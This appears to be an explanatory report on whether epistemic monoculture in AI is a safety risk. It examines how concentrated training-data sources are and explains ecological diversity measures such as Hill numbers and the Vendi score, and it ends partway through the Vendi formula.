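# Epistemic monoculture in AI: whether it is a safety risk, and how the diversity of knowledge sources can be measured

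## What epistemic monoculture is and why people worry about it

Epistemic monoculture is a state in which many people and institutions get their knowledge from a few similar sources or models. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and to how people form and justify beliefs. A country with a single newspaper would be an example. The current concern is about artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies run assistants that answer questions for more than a billion people, and the models behind those assistants learned from overlapping collections of text.

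Those models are language models, programs that predict text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, appends it and repeats. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) notes that much older programs also predicted text, by counting which words tend to follow which. Today's models use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and far more text.

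A model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a collection of text, called its corpus, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. In post-training, developers train it further on example instructions with good answers, on people's ratings of its responses, and on automatic rewards, for instance for solving a mathematics problem correctly. Post-training turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers politely and to the point. Sourati and colleagues argue that the statistical patterns of the corpus still drive most of the model's behaviour after post-training.

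Monoculture is a property of a whole population of sources and readers, so nobody can diagnose it from one model's answers. A model with a narrow range does little damage if its users also consult ten different ones. Fifty competing models could still form a monoculture if they all made the same claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) define epistemic diversity as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of model outputs. By this definition, a second answer that makes the same three points about the French Revolution as the first adds no diversity, even if it is written in a quite different style.

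### How many people use the same assistants

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its models had reached more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*; it had counted 900 million weekly users in late February. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and passed one billion on August 11, as SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts the increase over twelve months at 350 million. AI Mode, the version of Google's search engine that replies with a written answer, also reaches people who never open a chatbot, and had over a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active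 Users*.

These totals overlap, since many people use more than one product, and the companies count users differently (by the week, by the month, or simply as "active"). They also measure how many people use a product rather than how much they rely on it, so a person who asks for one recipe a month counts the same as a student who asks about everything. A 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and a Harvard economist offers some evidence on reliance. According to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, 28.3% of conversations sought guidance and 21.3% sought information, which together make up about half. Another 28.1% were about writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people who predominantly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. Readers of Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, who have newspapers and encyclopedias in their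 own languages, are therefore putting questions to the same company's models.

### Where the idea came from

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means a single crop grown over a wide area. Because the plants share the same weaknesses, they tend to fail together. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) note that reliance on one crop led to the spread of potato blight and contributed to the Irish famine of the 1840s. They see a similar pattern in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, before which large, interconnected banks had behaved alike.

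Computer security adopted the analogy early, because one flaw in a popular program exposes every machine that runs it. Legal scholars then applied it to credit scoring, where lenders' methods had converged and failed together when the economy worsened. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled the idea mathematically. They define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, for example to screen job applicants. They proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Earlier writers had assumed that sharing an algorithm improved decisions in normal times but led to disaster when conditions changed.

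Language models widened the subject from decisions to knowledge. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defined knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and worth having. If everyone thinks a document in an archive is not worth the trip, its contents are lost in practice, even though the document is safe. Peterson distinguished this from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose quality and rare content. Knowledge collapse happens to a society, whose members can notice the problem and look for what is missing.

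The phrase has since acquired another use. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar study an economy in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared general knowledge. Advice from AI replaces some of that effort. The danger here is that people stop contributing, which could happen however varied the AI's advice is.

This worry is old. Peterson mentions the twelfth-century Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had led people to stop memorising and comparing texts, so errors were repeated. The farming analogy also has limits, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against drawing conclusions from it alone. It arguably understates how hard errors are to detect, because a mistake that everyone shares is not easy to see, unlike a rotten potato. But it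 overstates how hard they are to correct, since a developer who finds an error in a widely used model can fix it for all users at once.

### Six claims in one worry

The case for concern about AI depends on six claims. Each can be false while the rest are true, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

1. A few sources supply much of the text from which models learn. Developers may compete fiercely and still draw on the same public archives, such as Common Crawl, a free copy of a large part of the web.

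2. Training narrows the range further. Sourati and colleagues argue that it favours patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise, and smooths over those of minorities. This could happen with a perfectly balanced corpus. It could also fail to happen with a lopsided one, if post-training taught the model to bring up less common views.

3. Different models give similar answers and make the same mistakes. Even this contains two claims, since models might all reach for the same metaphor in a poem and yet get different exam questions wrong.

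4. People's ideas and beliefs move towards what the models say. Uniform answers have no such effect on readers who ignore them or who check elsewhere. Peterson's own model allows for people who seek out rare knowledge because they expect it to pay.

5. The results feed the next models. Text that people write under the influence of AI, and text that AI writes outright, enters later corpora. This link breaks if developers filter such text well, or if enough independent human writing continues to flow in.

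6. The outcome is dangerous. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of how models narrow the topics they cover, concedes that "output homogenisation is not an issue in and of itself". If every assistant gives the same boiling point for water, nothing has gone wrong. Sourati and colleagues likewise accept that some standardisation makes it easier for people to communicate and coordinate.

The first five claims are about what happens, so measurement can in principle settle them. The last claim, that the result is dangerous, also depends on what people do with the answers and where they would otherwise have got their information. Someone who turns to an assistant after years of reading one partisan website may well end up with a wider view.

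### Three harms

"Dangerous" can mean several things here, and the harms that writers have in mind do not require the same links of the chain.

One harm is a narrower stock of knowledge. Facts, methods and viewpoints that seldom appear in models' outputs drop out of use, even if nobody comes to believe anything false. Peterson suggests a historical parallel in Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth goes round the Sun. Later astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if his works had not been neglected. The harm is also political, because what people hear about often shapes what they consider important. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns that a few dominant institutions, many of them private, would gain the power to decide which knowledge circulates. This harm occurs only if people use AI in place of other sources. If they use it alongside them, the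 stock of knowledge may even grow.

Shared errors are a separate problem because they can occur on the first day of use, even if nobody's beliefs drift over the years and no model learns from another's output. If three advisers are each wrong on one question in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together on one question in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three repeat the answers of the same model, they are wrong together on one question in ten. Each adviser makes as many mistakes as before on average, but a second opinion never catches one. The same problem can arise when AI systems check each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes systems in which several AI agents work on a task together, partly so that one can catch another's mistakes. Agents that run on the same model can all fail on the same input, and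 agents on different models may still share blind spots because their designs, training data and training methods are similar.

The third harm, which researchers call lock-in, is that false beliefs become hard to correct. People normally notice errors because somebody disagrees, often somebody who has read different things. Under lock-in, fewer people disagree. A user picks up a belief from a model and repeats it in writing, a later model is trained on that writing, and the next user meets the belief again in what looks like an independent source. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related process for the meanings of words. When models all resolve an ambiguous term in the same way, rival conceptions disappear, along with the "friction and raw material" people use to make better distinctions. Lock-in is probably the most serious of the three harms, since it would disable the usual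 means of repairing the other two. It is also the most speculative, because it needs nearly the whole chain to hold, including models being trained on model output.

### Where researchers stand

Some researchers see epistemic monoculture as a serious long-term risk. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar responses. They wrote of "long-term AI safety risks". Sourati and colleagues, who review work from psychology, linguistics and computer science, fear that reliance on the same few models will reduce the differences in thinking that help groups solve problems and adapt.

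Others question how these measurements have been interpreted. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that models can agree "too much" only relative to an expected level of agreement, which the analyst chooses, and that a different choice can make estimates of monoculture virtually disappear. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three central results of the study by Jiang and colleagues. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but left open whether one exists.

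A third group accepts the uniformity, at least for the sake of argument, and asks how bad it would be. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that algorithmic monoculture is less problematic than its critics suppose, because some common objections fail and the stronger ones, about the information that a variety of algorithms can supply, are not decisive. Their main example is hiring, however, and conclusions about hiring do not automatically apply to what a society knows.

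These three camps overlap. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist at MIT, co-wrote the 2021 paper that proved a shared algorithm can do harm and two of the sceptical papers of 2026. Jiang and colleagues disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about the third claim in the chain, how alike different models' answers are, while Hedden and Raghavan address the sixth. A reader could accept that models answer alike, doubt that this has yet changed what anyone believes, and still object to a hospital that checks one model's diagnosis by asking a nearly identical model.

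## Where training text comes from and how concentrated the sources are

Most large open corpora begin with Common Crawl, the free web archive. The non-profit behind it has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as a snapshot. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 71 snapshots and counted an average of 2.74 billion saved pages in each. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, lists C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC among the corpora that different teams have made from the archive, and says the web text behind the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models also comes from it. Because these corpora share a source, they differ mostly in what each team removes.

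### How developers turn web pages into a corpus

The first loss happens during the crawl, when a program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Paris points out that no later step can bring back a page the crawler never fetched. Developers then extract the main text and drop the menus, headers and footers. Visokay and colleagues found that only 58% of saved pages had at least 500 characters of usable text.

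Software next identifies the language of each page. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that Nemotron-CC kept only English pages. The same filter would discard 37.3% of the text pages in the August 2026 snapshot, which had no detectable English. Another 25.0% mixed English with another language, and whether those pages survive depends on how strict the filter is.

Dataset makers filter text for quality with simple rules and with classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes rules that remove, for example, very short texts or any text with curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the makers of RedPajama trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia-level writing from random web pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the company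 Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality, from 0 to 5. It then trained a simpler program to imitate those scores, used it to score hundreds of millions more snippets, and kept only those that scored at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) estimate in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that less than a tenth of FineWeb's text passes this filter.

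Both classifiers give higher scores to text that reads like an encyclopedia or a textbook, so a farmer's blunt forum post about a failed crop may score badly even if every word is true. Filters for "undesirable" content can also remove more than their makers intend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite evidence that some of them remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Code is filtered in similar ways. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. The version prepared for training includes code in only 15 languages and formats, and only if a classifier rated it educational and well documented.

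Developers also remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, many teams use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers so that similar documents get mostly the same numbers. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a family of French-English models, reports that removing near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots eliminated 80% of the text and left 4.83 trillion tokens. Some of the removed text is useless. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Chinese-English model, reports 156,000 copies of one drop-down menu of month names. Deduplication probably makes a corpus more varied, because a press release that a thousand sites copied shrinks to one copy and rarer text makes up a larger share of the whole. But the corpus then no longer reflects how widely people repeated something.

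Finally, developers choose how much of each source to use, and most of what they use is web text. It makes up about 80% of the 450 billion tokens used to train *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with an auditable training run. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put filtered Common Crawl at over 80% of the training text for Llama and GPT-3. Of the Index model's 2.8 trillion training tokens, 6% were code and roughly 10% came from a curated set of books, encyclopedias, academic papers and science material. The data for *K2-V2* (2025), another documented model, included 238 billion tokens of code, 15 billion of Wikipedia, 11.3 billion of academic abstracts and 10.7 billion from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

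Such figures can understate the influence of the smaller sources. The Index team, for example, raised the share of its curated set late in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training on 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion more that combined the developers' best material with practice in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Overlap between sources has a similar effect. The OPEN-1B team used two filtered versions of Common Crawl without removing the pages they shared, so a page that both filters favoured could count twice.

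### Many websites, few languages

The first claim in the chain, that a few sources supply much of the text, is true of archives but much less true of websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked web domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a domain. In August 2026, the most central 0.001% of domains, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, held 2.7% of the text pages in Common Crawl. The next 1% or so, which includes universities, national newspapers and government bodies, held 26.7%. The remaining 99%, which includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a financial planner in Argentina, held 70.5%.

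These shares describe the raw archive. The most central sites are not always the largest, and a filter that prefers encyclopedic prose could well shift the balance towards institutions. Even so, the starting material, at least, comes from more than a handful of websites. The next section explains how to turn such uneven shares into a single measure of diversity.

Languages are far more concentrated. According to *Holes in the web*, an Aeon essay by a Cornell University researcher, English makes up 44% of Common Crawl, although only about 20% of the world's people speak it. About 7.5% speak Hindi, which makes up 0.2% of the archive, so English has roughly eighty times as much text per speaker. Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04%. A developer can compensate by giving scarce languages more weight in training, but repeating the same Tamil pages adds no new knowledge.

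### Knowledge that nobody put online

Some knowledge never becomes training text because it is not written down. For centuries, members of the Neeruganti community managed the connected lakes that supplied Bengaluru, in southern India. They controlled the flow of water, cleared silt and advised farmers on what to plant, depending on the rains. The Aeon essay describes how distant dams, borewells and centralised planning displaced them. The city now floods in some months and runs short of water in others, and people who restore its lakes often ask Neeruganti elders for advice. The elders' knowledge is unwritten, and they pass it on orally in their own language.

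One community is little evidence of how wide the gap is, but research on medicinal plants suggests that it is wide. In a study of North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea that the essay cites, more than 75% of 12,495 plant uses were known in only one local language. AI did not cause this gap, since a Bengaluru resident would also have trouble finding the Neerugantis' methods with a newspaper and a search engine. But AI adds a risk that people who get a fluent answer from an assistant will see less reason to ask the elders.

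### Blocked crawlers, licences and lost visitors

The supply of human writing is also changing. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a file of instructions at the top level of a website. After OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these instructions, many owners began using them to restrict AI crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 domains behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and *terms.txt* (2026) summarises the results. In April 2023, hardly any of the text came from sites whose robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, such sites accounted for more than 5% of all tokens, and more than 25% of those from the domains that owners kept most up to date. Terms of service, which set legal conditions for using a site, restricted 45% of C4.

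Later counts of sites that block AI crawlers depend on which sites the researchers included. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked GPTBot. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from the web-scraping company Zyte, reports that 12.7% of top sites block AI crawlers by name and a further 27.2% block all bots. Among the sites that IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers, 41.3% block Common Crawl's crawler and 38.1% block GPTBot. A research review in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a surge in blocking followed by slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers.

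The diversity of knowledge depends more on which sites block AI crawlers than on how many do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets with ratings of their factual reliability and found that 55.4% of the highly factual outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of the least factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar divide: among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

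It is less clear how far this has changed the corpora. The share of FineWeb's tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025, but blocking is only one possible cause. More than 20% of the tokens that entered FineWeb-Edu before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. Yet when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran Hugging Face's educational scorer on FineWeb, the share of text that passed had risen slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This is more reassuring about style than about substance, because the scorer rates how a snippet reads and cannot distinguish a reporter's account from a rewrite of it. According to a workshop report by the IETF, an internet standards body, at least one AI vendor was relaxed about the opt-outs because plenty of tokens remained, but the number of tokens doesn't measure whether a corpus has lost its best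 newspapers.

Paid licences make developers' corpora differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block those of its competitors. Other owners have restricted indirect access to their text. Willison (2025) noted that Reddit moved to keep most of its pages out of the Internet Archive after it caught AI companies collecting them there. Licensing deals could make models differ more from one another, but they also favour companies that can pay, so corpora may become more varied while the number of developers falls.

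Publishers also lose readers to AI, whether or not they block it. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults, who were less likely to click on a result when an AI summary appeared. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Blocking AI crawlers can increase the loss. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites research in which news publishers that blocked them lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

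Losing writers threatens Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow more than losing revenue does. Volunteers write both sites, and most contributors start as readers. If a programmer asks an AI assistant instead, nobody posts a public answer that other people and later models could learn from. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor, asked in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) what would fuel future models if people stopped creating knowledge independently of them.

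### How much of the web AI now writes

AI is also a growing source of the text that crawlers collect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of text pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages and corrected for its errors, partly by testing it on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

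Other estimates of how much of the web is written with AI range from a tenth to a half, largely because they count different pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, examined English pages of every age and then those published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive. The marketing agency Graphite, whose figures Axios reported, counted only articles and lists.

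| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | over one-third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
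| Axios (Graphite) | New English articles and lists, since early 2025 | about half |

The estimates differ mostly because some include old pages, and nobody could have written a page from 2015 with ChatGPT. But two estimates for English pages of all ages, from the same archive and within weeks of each other, still differ by a factor of three. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that AI had only edited and adjusted for pages the detector missed, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The amount of AI text is uncertain, but both teams found it rising. Graphite's flat line is compatible with that rise, because a steady stream of new AI articles still adds to the total.

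AI text has increased most in the part of the web that seemed most varied. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least central domains, compared with 11.6% in the most central and about 6% on government and university sites. Small businesses such as roofing contractors and dog-walking services still have their own websites, but more of them now get their wording from the same few models. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but similarity was low in both groups, averaging 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others on a scale where identical texts score 1. A later section covers how such text affects the models that learn from it.

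### What leading developers disclose

Researchers can describe open corpora in this detail because the makers published them. The leading companies have mostly not published theirs. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of the training data. California now requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argued that the companies were not taking the law seriously.

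The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used in a given medium, such as text, according to the Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that they must also list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, although models released before August 2025 have another year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

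Developers have published many summaries under the rule, but these give limited information. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group that tracks compliance, found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but omitted the version, so outsiders cannot look up the pages. In its later *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL reported finding 80 summaries and judged another 46 to be missing. It gave top marks to small open developers such as Pleias, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

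OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one of the more informative summaries from a leading company. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top band on the form, and names Common Crawl as a source. It also discloses private datasets, conversations with ChatGPT users, and synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It lists categories, such as "legal and government resources", instead of domain names. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, names no datasets and refers only to sectors such as education and research.

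### How much developers' corpora overlap

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) draws on developers' own papers to establish that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi models all used parts of Common Crawl, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM models also used Wikipedia and books. This is good evidence that developers share sources, but their papers describe older models, and companies that draw on the same archive could still select quite different text from it.

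Researchers can directly measure how much open corpora overlap. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which two teams filtered independently from Common Crawl, shared 9.19 billion Turkish tokens. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX shared 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX shared only 0.41 billion. A corpus of PDF documents had almost no overlap with the web collections. The same number of shared tokens can be most of a small corpus but a small fraction of a large one, so one figure is rarely enough to show how similar two corpora are.

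Different filters also produce distinguishable corpora from the same source. The fingerprints study found that a program could identify fairly reliably which of seven web corpora a passage came from, even though all seven derive from Common Crawl. Corpora built without Common Crawl can differ much more. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain material, had less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names in common with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains.

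Outsiders can only roughly estimate where the training text for the most widely used models comes from. The deduplicated Common Crawl text in the Gaperon study came to 4.83 trillion tokens, mostly or entirely English. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion. Unless OpenAI filtered much more loosely or repeated text many times, over half of that material must have come from other sources, such as text in other languages, code, partners' archives or the output of earlier models. Some of it may be unique to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* likewise mentions purchased datasets and physical texts. But rival companies can buy the same books, and OpenAI also used text from other companies' models, so private sources can still overlap. If every developer published the list of crawled domains already requested in the EU form, researchers could measure at least the overlap in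 web sources.

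## How to measure the diversity of sources

Even if a developer published a list of ten million crawled domains, the corpus could still be narrow, because one domain might supply half the text, or a million domains might carry the same press releases. Ecologists faced a similar problem when they compared the wildlife of different forests, and many of the diversity measures researchers now apply to text and AI models come from ecology.

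### Three meanings of "diversity"

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) adopts Stirling's 2007 framework, which splits diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of kinds. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are. A country that gets a third of its electricity each from coal, nuclear and wind power has more disparity than one that relies equally on three types of coal, although both have the same variety and balance.

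These parts of diversity can move in opposite directions. If a corpus gains a thousand small blogs while one encyclopedia's share grows from 10% to 40%, its variety rises but its balance falls. Both the developer who calls the new version more diverse and the critic who calls it less diverse could be telling the truth. Stirling also proposed a formula that combined all three parts in one score, but later researchers found flaws in it.

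### What to count

An auditor first has to decide what the items are and how to sort them into kinds. In ecology, the items are usually individual animals or plants and the kinds are species, but there is no such obvious choice for text.

Documents are the easiest unit to count, but their number mostly shows how big a corpus is. Domains are nearly as easy to count, but Reddit is one domain with millions of writers, while a newspaper chain may run dozens of local sites that share most of their stories. Grouping domains by owner solves the problem with newspaper chains but not the one with Reddit, and it requires ownership records that can be hard to find. Software can easily detect languages, which greatly affect whose knowledge a corpus contains, but a translated press release can raise the number of languages without adding any new information.

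Counting claims comes closest to measuring epistemic diversity, but software has to split each text into separate statements and decide which ones mean the same thing, and mistakes in either step change the score. Viewpoints are even harder to count, because someone must first list the possible views. An auditor who sorts articles on immigration into "for" and "against", for example, can find at most two viewpoints. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that when several people label the same text and the majority decides, the perspectives of some groups can disappear altogether. Majority voting is a standard way to make labels reliable, but it can therefore remove some of the diversity the auditor wanted to measure.

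The items can also be AI models. Hodel and West calculated the effective number of distinct models in a group, but they gave every model the same weight, so in their experiments this was just the number of models. In a real market, the natural weight is each model's share of use. If five assistants answered 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of all questions, they would be as diverse as about 3.2 equally popular ones. If the assistants with 20% and 10% ran on the same underlying model, the figure would drop to 2.6.

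### Effective numbers

The simplest score is the number of kinds, which ecologists call richness. It gives a source with one article the same weight as a source with a million.

Other common scores take shares into account but are hard to interpret. Suppose a corpus draws equally on 1,000 publishers and 900 withdraw. The Gini-Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen texts come from different publishers, falls only from 0.999 to 0.990. Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the publisher of a random text is, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that such indices "are not themselves diversities" and that researchers should convert them into effective numbers. An effective number is the number of equally common sources that would give the same index value. In this example, it falls from 1,000 to 100 with either index.

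The ecologist Hill brought these conversions into one family in 1973. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, give the general formula. If S kinds have the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the effective number of order q is:

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_S^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much weight the common kinds receive.

- At q = 0 every share counts as 1, so D(0) = S, the plain number of kinds.
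- At q = 1 the formula would require division by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches D(1) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This is the exponential of Shannon entropy, or Hill-Shannon diversity.
- At q = 2 the formula becomes D(2) = 1 / Σ pᵢ², the inverse Simpson index.
- As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

Ten sources that each supply 10% of a corpus score 10 at every order. If one source instead supplies 55% and the other nine supply 5% each, the count is still 10. The entropy is 0.55 × ln(1/0.55) + 9 × 0.05 × ln(1/0.05) = 0.329 + 1.348 = 1.677, and its exponential is about 5.3. The inverse Simpson index is 1/(0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 1/0.325, or about 3.1.

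| Mix of sources | Count (q = 0) | Hill-Shannon (q = 1) | Inverse Simpson (q = 2) | 1 / largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Two at 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One at 87%, thirteen at 1% | 14 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

No order is the correct one, so researchers must choose how sensitive they want the measure to be to rare and to common kinds, as Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) stress. The inverse Simpson index and the largest share are suited to detecting dominance by one supplier, but they are poor guides to the loss of rare knowledge. If the thirteen small sources in the last row vanished, the inverse Simpson index would fall only from 1.3 to 1, while the count would fall from 14 to 1. Chao and colleagues advise reporting at least the orders 0, 1 and 2.

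The last two rows also show why one effective number is not enough. A mix of two equal sources and a mix of one dominant source and thirteen very small ones both have a Hill-Shannon diversity of about 2, but only the second mix contains any alternatives that a developer could build on. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore interpret the effective number together with the share of the most common item.

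If two corpora share no sources and each has an effective number of 50, an equal mixture of them has an effective number of 100. Because of this doubling property, it is meaningful to call one corpus twice as diverse as another when comparing effective numbers, but not when comparing entropies.

A single large share limits how high a diversity score can be. English makes up an estimated 44% of Common Crawl, according to the Aeon essay, so the archive's inverse Simpson score for languages cannot exceed 1/0.44², or about 5.2, even if thousands of other languages shared the rest equally. The score also depends on what counts as a kind. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into three tiers. If each tier counts as one kind, the archive's Hill-Shannon diversity is only 2.0. Counting each domain as a kind would give a far higher score for the same pages.

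### Allowing for similarity

Hill's formula treats any two kinds as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold object in *Measuring diversity* that this makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different species. The same problem arises with news sources. If ten newspapers each supply 10% of a corpus and all print the same news agency's report, a reader of one learns nothing from the other nine. Every Hill number is still 10, whereas a measure that accounts for similarity gives 1.

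Such a measure needs a similarity score for each pair of sources, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Call the score for sources i and j Zᵢⱼ. Rao's quadratic entropy is the expected difference between two items drawn at random:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ (1 − Zᵢⱼ)

For the ten reprints, every Zᵢⱼ is 1 and Q is 0. For ten unrelated reports, Q is 0.9, because two random draws have a 90% chance of landing on different sources. Leinster and Cobbold convert Q into an effective number, 1/(1 − Q), which is 1 for the reprints and 10 for the unrelated reports. If five newspapers reprint the agency's report and five send their own reporters, and these six reports have nothing in common, Q is 0.7 and the effective number is 3.3.

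This is the order 2 member of a wider family of measures. Leinster and Cobbold first calculate how ordinary each source is, meaning its average similarity to a randomly chosen item. They then combine these averages much as Hill combined shares. If no two sources have anything in common, each source's ordinariness equals its share, and the result is the Hill number.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use the similarity scores differently. They arrange the scores for n items in an n-by-n table, divide every entry by n, and calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue shows how much of the collection lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the Hill-Shannon formula:

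Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

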